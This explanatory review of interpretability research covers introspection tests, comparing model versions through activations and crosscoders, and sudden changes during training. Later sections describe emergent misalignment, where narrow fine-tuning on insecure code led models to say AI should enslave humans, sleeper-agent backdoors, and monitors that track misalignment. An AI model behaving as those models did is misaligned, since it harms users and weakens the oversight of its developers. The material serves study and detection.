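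In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the percentage profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75 instead. The cost price is 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Before the 114th token, the model could still end up with either a profit or a loss. It then sampled "loss" as that token, and the outcome distribution moved sharply towards the wrong answer, "3% loss". Steering towards the right answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never after it. A statistical method found change points at the same tokens in the outcome distribution and the steering success rate.

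The shared change point fits the idea that the model's internal state became committed at that token. But the token also became part of the text. Once the text includes "Now, we can calculate the loss", the model has to continue from it, so both measures would fall even if the hidden state just before the token had been almost evenly balanced. The evidence is also limited. The method can require generating millions of tokens for one response, so Zur and colleagues steered on only four examples. They report a moderate correlation of 0.57 between steering success and the answer's unsteered probability.

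A second experiment partly separates information in the text from information specific to the model's hidden state. Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict Llama's outcome distribution on ten maths questions, using either Llama's own hidden states or those of Gemma-2 2B reading the same text. At layer 8, the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Another model could therefore get most of the information the probes used from the text alone. The remaining difference may reflect something specific to Llama's state, or Gemma's states may just suit this task less well.

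### A raised probability of "yes"

Some experiments treat the model's answer as a report on its own hidden states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to a model's hidden states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that re-examined the result in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. But it also reports that injection made open models more likely to answer yes to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" If injection makes a "yes" more likely whatever the question, a "yes" about injected thoughts is not evidence that the model noticed anything.

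*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO". This difference averaged −3.96 without an injection. A strong injection at the first layer raised it by 3.19, so "NO" still led by an average of 0.77. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "YES" would rise from about 2% to 32%. The model scored 97.3% on a measure that corrects for its initial preference for "NO", which looks like excellent detection. Control questions test whether the injection creates a general bias toward "YES".

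The same injection raised the logit difference by 3.22 on questions whose right answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the increases on the two kinds of question were almost identical in size and had a correlation of 0.999. The bias towards "YES" therefore explains the whole effect in this model. Another post, *Introspection or confusion?*, reports the same pattern in Mistral 22B and smaller models.

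*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.999 between the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but took it as evidence against a general bias because the average signal on its control question, whether 1 + 1 = 3, was close to zero. A general bias would make the two signals rise and fall together, so the correlation does not support that interpretation. An average near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out. In Hahami and colleagues' data, the control signal was 1.66 logits at the first layer and about −0.4 at the later ones, but averaged only 0.02 over the eight layers tested.

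Hahami and colleagues then asked questions that the model could not answer correctly just by favouring "YES". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which sentence it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It also picked the more strongly altered of two sentences up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Both results depended on injecting the concept in the early layers. In these tests the output depended on which hidden states the researchers had altered and by how much, even though the yes-or-no answer had not shown this.

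The scale on which researchers report a control matters as much as having one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. With a document in the prompt explaining how a model might notice an injection, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. On factual questions with obvious answers, the average probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.

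But the probability of "yes" on those factual questions started very close to 0% or 100%, where even a large change in logits barely changes the probability. For a single question, going from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 82. The same multiplication would raise a probability of 0.002% to only 0.16%, which is within the change that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed. On questions where the model was less certain, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 percentage points, and in several conditions it moved more than on the question about injection. Reporting the controls in logits would show whether the bias was absent.

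Other results from the same study are evidence against a uniform bias. With a poetic document in the prompt, injection lowered the probability of "yes", and random noise of the same strength as the concept vectors had almost no effect. The logit lens also showed the probability of "yes" approaching 100% around layers 58 to 62 under injection, then falling sharply in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers. Lens error could distort the size of that peak, but a fixed bias in the lens would affect runs with and without injection alike, so it would not explain why they differ.

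A stricter control uses questions closer in form to the one about injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, depending on the layer, and neither model did so in the 80 trials without one. Injection hardly changed the models' answers to simple questions whose answer is no. At many layers, though, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at a layer where this was rare, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The bias toward answering yes was thus partly specific to prompts of this kind, and factual questions alone would not have revealed it.

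At that layer, the real question still produced more "yes" answers than any of the controls, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection remains. The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the injected concept was. This suggests that the models can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it.

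Following the effect of an injected vector through the layers gives more direct evidence than a yes-or-no answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows it from the injection to features called evidence carriers in the layers just after. These suppress "gate" features in late layers, which otherwise keep the model from reporting that it detected the injection. When the researchers switched off evidence carriers, the main gate became more active, as this account predicts. Some carriers responded to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept was granite, and others to general features of the text, such as emphatic interjections.

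## Comparing the activations of two versions

Patching within one model shows which hidden states its later layers respond to, but not whether training changed them. To find that out, a researcher needs the weights of both versions. The basic measurement is a subtraction: run both versions on the same text and, at every layer ℓ and position t, calculate

δ(ℓ, t) = h_new(ℓ, t) − h_old(ℓ, t)

Subtracting one version's activations from the other's at each token and layer gives 3,200 difference vectors for a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers. These include vectors from the middle layers, which the theorems about output distributions don't cover. The vectors are hardly ever zero, so their size means little without a baseline.

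### Baselines for a difference

Rounding alone produces differences between runs of the same model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) ran an unmodified OLMo 2 model on two types of graphics processor, and the log-odds between its two possible answers differed by up to 0.10 nats for the same prompt. Laubrock therefore compared each altered run only with unaltered runs on the same hardware.

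Training adds further random variation, because repeating a fine-tuning run with a different random seed produces different weights even when the recipe is the same. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation in benchmark scores between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. The difference in activations between two runs with different seeds likewise estimates how much of δ is due to chance. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a check with several seeds for this reason.

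Comparing a model with one fine-tuned on something unrelated helps show whether a change is specific to what the model learned. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares four robot-control models trained on different sets of tasks. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, they scored 0.998 to 0.999 with each other in the middle of the network and 0.973 to 0.992 at the last layer. Switching to another output format had changed the late layers more than the choice of tasks did. Someone who compared only one of these models with its predecessor could easily have attributed the format's effect to the tasks.

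A stricter baseline is a copy of the model trained on data with nothing consistent to learn. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) used one to study weight changes, training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers after swapping the two labels in a random half of the pairs. Such a copy sees the same texts as the real fine-tune but with contradictory labels, so it would also make a good baseline for activations.

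### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) subtracted the hidden states of the original models from those of 33 fine-tuned models. Each fine-tuned model had received narrow training, for example on false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The team ran both the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, rather than text about these subjects, and averaged the difference, δ, at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens.

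The researchers interpreted these average differences by inserting them into a prompt that makes a model repeat words and recording which tokens the model predicted. For the model with a preference for cats, the tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across the types of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training. The researchers also added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's hidden states as the model answered unrelated prompts. When the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model's answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

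The team then gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. A grading model scored the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5, with a 2 for identifying the broad subject.

| What the agent could use | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
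| Outputs only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The internal comparison therefore revealed much that 50 questions did not. But the team suspects that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training examples shared a subject, so a model could lower its loss by encoding that subject whatever the text was about.

They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned hidden state's component along the average difference with the original model's component. Loss rose on the fine-tuning data in all three models. On ordinary text it fell in two of them, so the trace had been making their predictions worse there. As a control, they repeated the replacement along differences between pairs of hidden states from the original model, which is better than using random vectors because those may point in directions that don't affect the model's output. The effects were close to zero except in the third model, Gemma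 3 1B, where fine-tuning had moved the hidden states so far that replacing the component along any direction made predictions worse.

Adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the trace. Adding a tenth as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text reduced it substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged more than 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the added text also made the training less effective at teaching the intended false facts. Broad chat-tuning left little or no readable trace. So a clear trace on unrelated text is good evidence that narrow training changed the model, but training on varied data can change a model without leaving one.

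### Rotations, norms and small features

The length of δ can exaggerate a change. Suppose a later version of a model rotates every hidden state by 90 degrees. The state (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (−4, 3), which is 7.1 away from where it was, yet the model can behave exactly as before, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out. If every hidden state doubles in length instead, this one moves by 5, although its direction stays the same. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports longer hidden states in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version.

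Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids both problems. Within each version, it subtracts the average hidden state from every text's hidden state and takes the dot product for each pair of texts. It then compares the two resulting tables. Rotating the states doesn't change the dot products, and the score is normalised so that multiplying all the states by the same factor doesn't change it either. A score of 1 means that the texts have the same arrangement in both versions.

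CKA can miss a small but important change because it depends mostly on the directions with high variance. Suppose the hidden states vary along two directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and training replaces the second with unrelated noise of the same size. CKA is still 0.9999. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the method behind Nielsen and colleagues' similarity scores, does not weight directions by variance, so it gives correlations of 1 and 0, which average 0.5. If the second direction determined whether the model answered "yes" or "no", the lower score describes the change better.

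But CCA also gives full weight to directions that contain only noise, and when there are no more texts than dimensions, it can find perfect correlations between unrelated data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists two variants: SVCCA, which drops unimportant directions, and PWCCA, which gives them less weight.

*PRISM* (2026) compares three models before and after reinforcement learning, on three kinds of text, and reports a CKA above 0.998 at every layer. It concludes that reinforcement learning added no further shift in representation. However, the study averaged the hidden states over all positions in a prompt before comparing them. Reinforcement learning could have changed the states at a few positions, or along a direction with little variance, without noticeably lowering the score.

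### Testing one version's probe on the other

To test whether a model still encodes a particular property, a probe is more direct than an overall similarity score. In a probe transfer test, the researcher trains a linear probe on one version's hidden states and applies it to the other's. If that probe fails but a new probe trained on the second version succeeds, the property is still present but encoded in a different direction. If both fail, a linear probe can no longer recover the property. Laubrock first standardises each version's hidden states separately, so that a change in scale doesn't count as a change in direction.

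Laubrock studied six open base models and their post-trained versions, using German texts written by a person or an AI. The study scored judges by d′, which is 0 if a judge can't distinguish the two kinds of text and negative if it ranks them the wrong way round. On short chat messages, linear probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while the post-trained models' own answers scored between −0.81 and 0.28 on the same prompts. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. According to the tests, this drop came mainly from how the models turned the represented information into an answer, although in several cases the representation changed as well.

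The top token showed almost none of this, because in 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Only the log-odds between the two answers showed that the models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

A classifier that only counted words reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe on hidden states, so the probes may have detected simple vocabulary rather than a judgment the model had made. A probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. Tests of whether a probe transfers between versions therefore need to use the same texts for both, because a difference between texts can otherwise look like a difference between models.

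### Features learned from both versions

Probes can only find properties that somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of features from hidden states, don't have this limit. But separately trained dictionaries are hard to compare because each one numbers its features arbitrarily, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out.

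A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both versions. At each position, it calculates a single set of feature strengths fⱼ and uses it to rebuild both hidden states (leaving out a constant for each version):

h_old ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(old)

h_new ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(new)

Each feature has a separate direction d in each version. If that direction has zero length in the old version but not in the new one, the feature appears to exist only in the new version.

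Minder and colleagues found two ways in which this goes wrong. The original crosscoder pays a penalty for the length of every direction, which keeps the number of active features low. In a simplified case with a single feature of strength 1, the crosscoder picks the length s that minimises

(c − s)² + λs

where c is the feature's true length and λ is the penalty. The best choice is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With a penalty of 0.8, a true length of 1 in the new version becomes 0.6, but a true length of 0.3 in the old version becomes 0. The feature looks new although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

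The other error is to describe a shared feature twice, once for each version. Because the penalty sums the lengths, two entries add no more to it than one shared entry does. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly unique features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To check the labels, the researchers measured how well each "new" feature's direction explained the old version's hidden states. For Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled unique to the chat version failed this check. A different training rule, which keeps only a limited number of the strongest features and doesn't penalize length, largely removed both errors. The remaining features responded to things like false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and different kinds of requests the model refuses. Even this crosscoder can't distinguish a newly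 learned feature from an old one that has begun to respond to other inputs.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a crosscoder's dictionary has limited room and mostly holds features that both versions share, so it rarely includes features for the effects of narrow fine-tuning. The paper's method adds a loss term for the difference between the versions and keeps the shared features from accounting for that difference.

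### Moving activations from one version to the other

None of these comparisons shows whether a difference affects the output. For that, researchers copy activations between versions while both read the same text. If KL measures the distance from the new version's ordinary output, then

share removed = 1 − KL(with the patch) / KL(without the patch)

Minder and colleagues started with the base model's hidden state at the middle layer, added features from the chat version, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding all the features removed 59% of the divergence over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. On those early tokens, adding the half of the candidate features ranked most specific to the chat version removed 50%, while adding the other half removed 6%. These features therefore affect the output. The percentages don't measure changes to the upper layers,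 because every condition used the chat model's upper layers.

Token position also matters. Copying the chat version's complete hidden states only at template tokens, which separate the user's turn from the model's, removed at least as much divergence as the most specific half of the features did at all positions.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved a different kind of internal state between models, the key-value cache. Attention uses two vectors computed from each earlier hidden state, a key and a value, which the model keeps in this cache. They fine-tuned three models for 12 behaviours, then had the original model write its answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

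When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache, it picked up habits such as always answering in German. The fine-tuned model mostly lost these habits when it used the original's cache. One version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the original and 4.8% for the original using the fine-tuned version's full cache. Skills such as extracting structured records mostly did not transfer. For the habits, fine-tuning had changed how the model processed the prompt, while the skills depended on the new weights as the model wrote its answer.

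A behaviour may disappear after patching only because the patch disrupted the model's output. When Loos and Eberle gave fine-tuned models the original model's full cache on one parsing task, 17 to 41% of the answers became repetitive text. The evidence for a clear split between habits and skills also comes from one light form of fine-tuning, and the models relied less on the cache after stronger training.

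A patch can work in a different place from where training changed the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching finds where information starts to affect the behaviour, which can be many layers after the weights that produced it. Laubrock distinguished the two places by also joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. In the two models with suitable checkpoints, the weights behind the drop in sensitivity were in the early layers. From the middle layers on, however, copying the states at the positions after the text transferred the drop, while copying those at the positions of the text did not.

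Patching can also disprove a plausible explanation of what training changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) first copied a fine-tuned model's coordinates in its Fourier planes into the base model. These planes are pairs of directions that encode a periodic pattern. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the coordinates along a few directions in which the two versions differed most raised it to 73.0%. The change took up few dimensions, but most of it was outside the Fourier planes.

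### When fine-tuning reuses a mechanism

Two older studies used such tools to test whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they controlled. One model learned to count several letters in a string and was then fine-tuned to count only the letter b. In the fine-tuning data, b always or usually appeared one more time than a, so the model could keep counting a and add one. After fine-tuning, it seemed to have lost the ability to count a, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability in models fine-tuned with a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues call the removable part a "wrapper" around the old ability.

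A similar result appeared in models that write simple children's stories. After one kind of training against plot twists, 12% of a model's stories still contained one, the same share as for a control model that had never trained on stories with twists. After 30 steps of training towards twists, the share rose to 56% for the first model and 31% for the control. The first model had probably kept some of what it needed to write twists. In some settings, a higher learning rate could change the computation itself, so fine-tuning often produces a wrapper, but not always.

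In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on sentences such as "The apple is in box F", followed by a question about what a box contains. They identified 72 attention heads that, on their own, matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic scored 82%. In those versions, the same 72 heads alone still scored 72 to 73%, while random sets of heads scored about 1%.

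They then copied the outputs of certain heads that fetch the object's name from the arithmetic versions into Llama-7B. This alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned accuracy. Many answers thus changed from wrong to right while the model still solved the task in the same way. Fine-tuning had added some heads, for a total of 175 in the larger circuits, but they did the same jobs as the old ones. The study covers one task and three fine-tuned models, so it can't show how common this is.

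Recent work suggests that the training method affects how much a model's features change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders on Qwen models and found many features specific to the supervised fine-tuned version, but fewer and milder differences after reinforcement learning. This agrees with the Qwen team's finding that supervised fine-tuning changed the weights more. However, the crosscoder result relies on relative norms, so it is weaker if the crosscoders falsely labelled shared features as new.

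### Changes that the output hides

A model can also lose part of a mechanism without a visible effect when backup heads take over, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose the top token leads by 1.5 logits, and one attention head adds 2 logits to that lead. Deleting the head should put the runner-up ahead by 0.5. But if the backup heads restore 70% of the loss, as in the measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the lead only shrinks to 0.9 and the top token stays the same. The final normalisation can also compensate, because it scales up what remains if the deletion makes the hidden state shorter.

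If compression disabled that head, the backup heads could compensate in the same way, and the copy would still give the same top token. Comparing each head's output in the two versions would show that the main head's contribution had vanished and the backup heads' contributions had grown. Deleting the backup heads in both versions would also expose the change. The original would keep its top token because its main head still worked, while the copy would lose the 1.4 logits the backup heads had restored, and its top token would change.

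Two versions may also differ only on rare inputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) mentions "sleeper agents" among the models that researchers have examined by comparing internal states. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained these models to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. If one text in 10,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none.

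Comparing outputs is often enough to find differences that appear in a sample. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) report in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a language model asked to describe such differences did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Comparing activations has an advantage when the behaviour never appears in the sample, as with the narrowly trained models whose activations on ordinary web text revealed their training. That advantage shrinks if the developer mixed the trigger examples with enough unrelated data. The narrow fine-tuning study found that mixing weakened the traces in the activations, while the models could still learn much of what the training was meant to teach.

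## Sudden changes during training

Comparing two versions of a model shows that they differ, but not how the difference arose. Checkpoints saved between them can show at which step the top token changed. That change is always abrupt because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. It is harder to tell whether anything else in the model changed abruptly at the same step.

### How steady progress produces a jump

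Suppose only A and B have any real probability, and training raises the log-odds of B against A by 1 between each checkpoint and the next:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of B against A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of B | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Top token | A | A | tie | B | B |

The log-odds of B over A, here B's logit minus A's, rise at a constant rate, but the top token switches once, in the middle of the run. A record of only the top tokens would look much the same if the log-odds had stayed at −2 for the first half of the run and then jumped to 2.

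All-or-nothing scores for longer answers exaggerate the effect. Suppose a model has to get all 50 tokens of an answer right, each with the same probability and independently of the others. As that probability rises from 0.90 to 0.94, the share of exact matches goes only from 0.5% to 4.5%, but at 0.99 the share reaches 60%. On a graph of exact matches, the model seems to learn nothing for a while and then master the task.

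Sampling can also hide the early part of a steady rise. Suppose the log-odds of a rare kind of answer rise from −8 to −2, by 1 per checkpoint, and a researcher samples 400 answers at each checkpoint. The expected counts are 0.1, 0.4, 1, 3, 7, 19 and 48. The researcher would probably see no such answers at the first two or three checkpoints, even though the log-odds were already rising as fast as they did later.

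### The dispute over emergent abilities

These effects are central to a debate about larger models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) plotted accuracy against model scale and found step-like curves for tasks such as arithmetic and translation. They called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models could not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the steps came from the scoring. When they replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth. Hong and Hong (2025) note in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that Schaeffer and colleagues still allowed that some discontinuities could be real.

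However, sudden changes can still produce a smooth curve. If a model learns 1,000 facts, each in a single step but at different times, its average loss on them will fall smoothly. The individual jumps are visible only if a researcher plots the loss for each fact separately. The 2023 argument therefore removes one reason to believe in sudden internal changes, but it does not show that none occur.

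Hong and Hong report a threshold that they regard as real. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length of its words, how many were correct, and how varied its vocabulary was. These measures changed together early in training, when the output went from fragments to coherent words. Hong and Hong accept that a jump in accuracy alone is not enough evidence, so they chose measures that do not depend on a pass mark for a task.

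A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so if accuracy per letter rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of correct five-letter words rises from 3% to 59%. Hong and Hong also report that the transition does not appear in the ordinary loss curves, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues would predict if the word-based measures had made steady progress look like a jump. A threshold in the loss itself or in the logit gap would be harder to explain this way.

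The original dispute compared models of different sizes. In work from 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly ask the same question about checkpoints of one model, where they have more points to measure and can also examine the model's internals. Several of these studies report a continuous measure alongside the all-or-nothing one.

### Distances between neighbouring checkpoints

One way to avoid choosing a score is to compare whole output distributions. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, do this with a method physicists use to locate changes such as water turning to steam. They vary one setting, either the training step, the temperature or a number in the prompt, in equal increments. At each point, they average the output distributions for the L settings just below it, do the same for the L settings just above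 it, and calculate a distance between the two averages. A peak in this distance marks a possible transition.

They considered total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence but mostly use a third distance, which is less noisy to estimate from samples. Imagine an ideal classifier that reads a text and gives a probability c to the side the text really came from. The distance is the average of 2c − 1, which works out to

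D(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / (pᵢ + qᵢ)

The distance D ranges from 0, when the two sides are impossible to tell apart, to 1, when they can always be told apart. D is 0.0001 for the swapped near-tie, 0.18 for the cut lead and 0.76 for the reversed lead, the same order that total variation gives. Calculating D doesn't require a right answer, so researchers can use it with any prompt. In their tests, Arnold and colleagues sampled continuations of ten tokens, so D also covers differences that appear only after the first token.

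Steady change can also produce a peak in D, so a peak alone does not show that the change was sudden. For the five checkpoints in the table above, D between neighbours is 0.036, 0.056, 0.056 and 0.036. It is highest in the middle because the same change in log-odds moves more probability near a tie. If the log-odds had gone from −2 to 2 in a single step, D would have been 0.58, so the height of a peak can help distinguish sudden from steady change.

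A genuine peak can come from outside the model. When Arnold and colleagues raised the temperature of the smallest Pythia model on one prompt, they found two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.5. Between them the model wrote varied but sensible text, and above the second its output became random. Temperature changes neither the weights nor the top token for a given prefix. When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because the software that splits text into tokens uses one token for numbers just below 2021 and two from 2021 on.

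To study training, the team used Pythia checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps. They calculated distances between the checkpoints' outputs and, separately, between histograms of the weights in individual attention layers. With L set to 6, the outputs changed most at the very start of training and again around step 80,000. One layer's weights also changed quickly around step 80,000, and the team thinks the two changes may be connected.

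With L set to 1 and very short prompts, such as "I" or "?", sharp peaks appeared near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These peaks were outliers, where the output changed greatly at one checkpoint and returned almost to where it had been at the next. The team confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side. Someone with only two checkpoints, one of them an outlier, would have seen a large change and couldn't have known that it was temporary. The peaks also came at different steps for different prompts, which fits the idea that a smooth average can hide many separate jumps.

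### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers in 20% of samples on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave harmful answers to these questions. The model may have switched from one character to another at some point in the training.

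To see how the change develops, the team fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on secure or insecure code. Every ten steps they sampled answers for a judge to score and recorded the log-probabilities of misaligned choices. At first these log-probabilities changed quickly in both groups, so the early change was not specific to insecure code. After about 40 steps the groups separated. The log-probabilities kept rising steadily in the models trained on insecure code and levelled off or fell in the others, with no sudden jump in this continuous measure.

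In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similarly gradual pattern. In most of their runs, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow task fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules to see whether a model could learn the task equally well with much less misalignment, but none achieved this.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a later and more sudden onset of misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models, and two became misaligned with both random seeds. For each run that showed the effect, they found the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly more misaligned than one trained on secure code. By then, the models had learned 93% of the narrow task on average. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in misalignment stayed near zero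 until step 8 and then grew sharply.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping early usually prevents misalignment, whereas Betley and colleagues had concluded that it is too closely linked to task learning for early stopping to be a simple remedy. Both studies saw the narrow task improve first, so part of the disagreement is about how much task performance a developer would sacrifice. The studies also use different measures. Schreiber and Goldstein date the onset of misalignment by statistical significance in 720 sampled completions per model, a test that would miss a steady rise until it was large enough. Log-probabilities from the same checkpoints would show whether anything had changed before step 8.

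The choice of measure is also a matter of dispute. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, argue that alignment by its nature lacks a smooth and well-calibrated measure. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses one that is at least smooth. For each question there is one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length, and the margin is the average of

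log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

This is the counterpart of a logit gap for whole answers. The usual judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 and counts it as misaligned if the score is below 30. In Nadaf's experiments the judge used only about ten different scores, so the share of answers counted as misaligned depended heavily on how often it gave one particular score.

The margin and the judge ranked two kinds of training in opposite order. Nadaf compared training on insecure code with training on the same code presented as teaching material. The first update pushed the margin towards misaligned answers in both cases, but slightly further for the insecure version, with a difference of about 7% of the shared push. After 375 steps, the judge rated 1.8 to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the insecure models and 4.5 to 8.0% in the educational ones. So a small effect that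 was visible in log-probabilities from the first step could not be detected in sampled answers hundreds of steps later. The margin is limited too, because it covers only the answers that Nadaf chose in advance.

Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the overall change in outputs into separate aspects of behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. If so, a distance between output distributions would mostly have measured the change in style. Its peak would have reflected a real change, but a researcher who took it for the onset of misalignment would have dated the onset too early.

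### Did internal directions turn at the same step?

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a very small LoRA adapter, which adds two trainable vectors to a model's frozen weights. One vector reads from the hidden state and the other writes to it. With so few trainable numbers, a researcher can track each vector's direction during training. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition inside the model, with an abrupt turn in direction as misalignment began.

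Rao and colleagues repeated this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. At each step t, they took the adapter vector v from five steps earlier and five steps later and calculated

cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

The result is −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses direction. It spiked at step 200, but the misalignment rate did not change correspondingly. When training continued on safe advice and then on risky advice again, the result showed no comparable spike. It had many smaller peaks and troughs, both when the model's behavior was improving and when it was getting worse.

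This weakens the case for a general internal signature but doesn't disprove the original finding. Rao and colleagues also make a loose comparison between the spike from the small adapter and a misalignment curve from a much larger one. Plotting both from the same run, at the same steps, would be a direct test.

Their study also contains a sudden behavioural change with an ordinary cause, a difference in answer length. After risky training, only 40 examples of safe advice made the misalignment rate collapse, and it stayed low even after a second round of risky training, as though the model had switched back and become resistant. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again.

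In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden states instead of adapter weights. They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average hidden state had moved along each direction, and a monitor used these seven measurements to predict the misalignment rate. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor raised an alarm by the checkpoint where the measured rate passed 6%.

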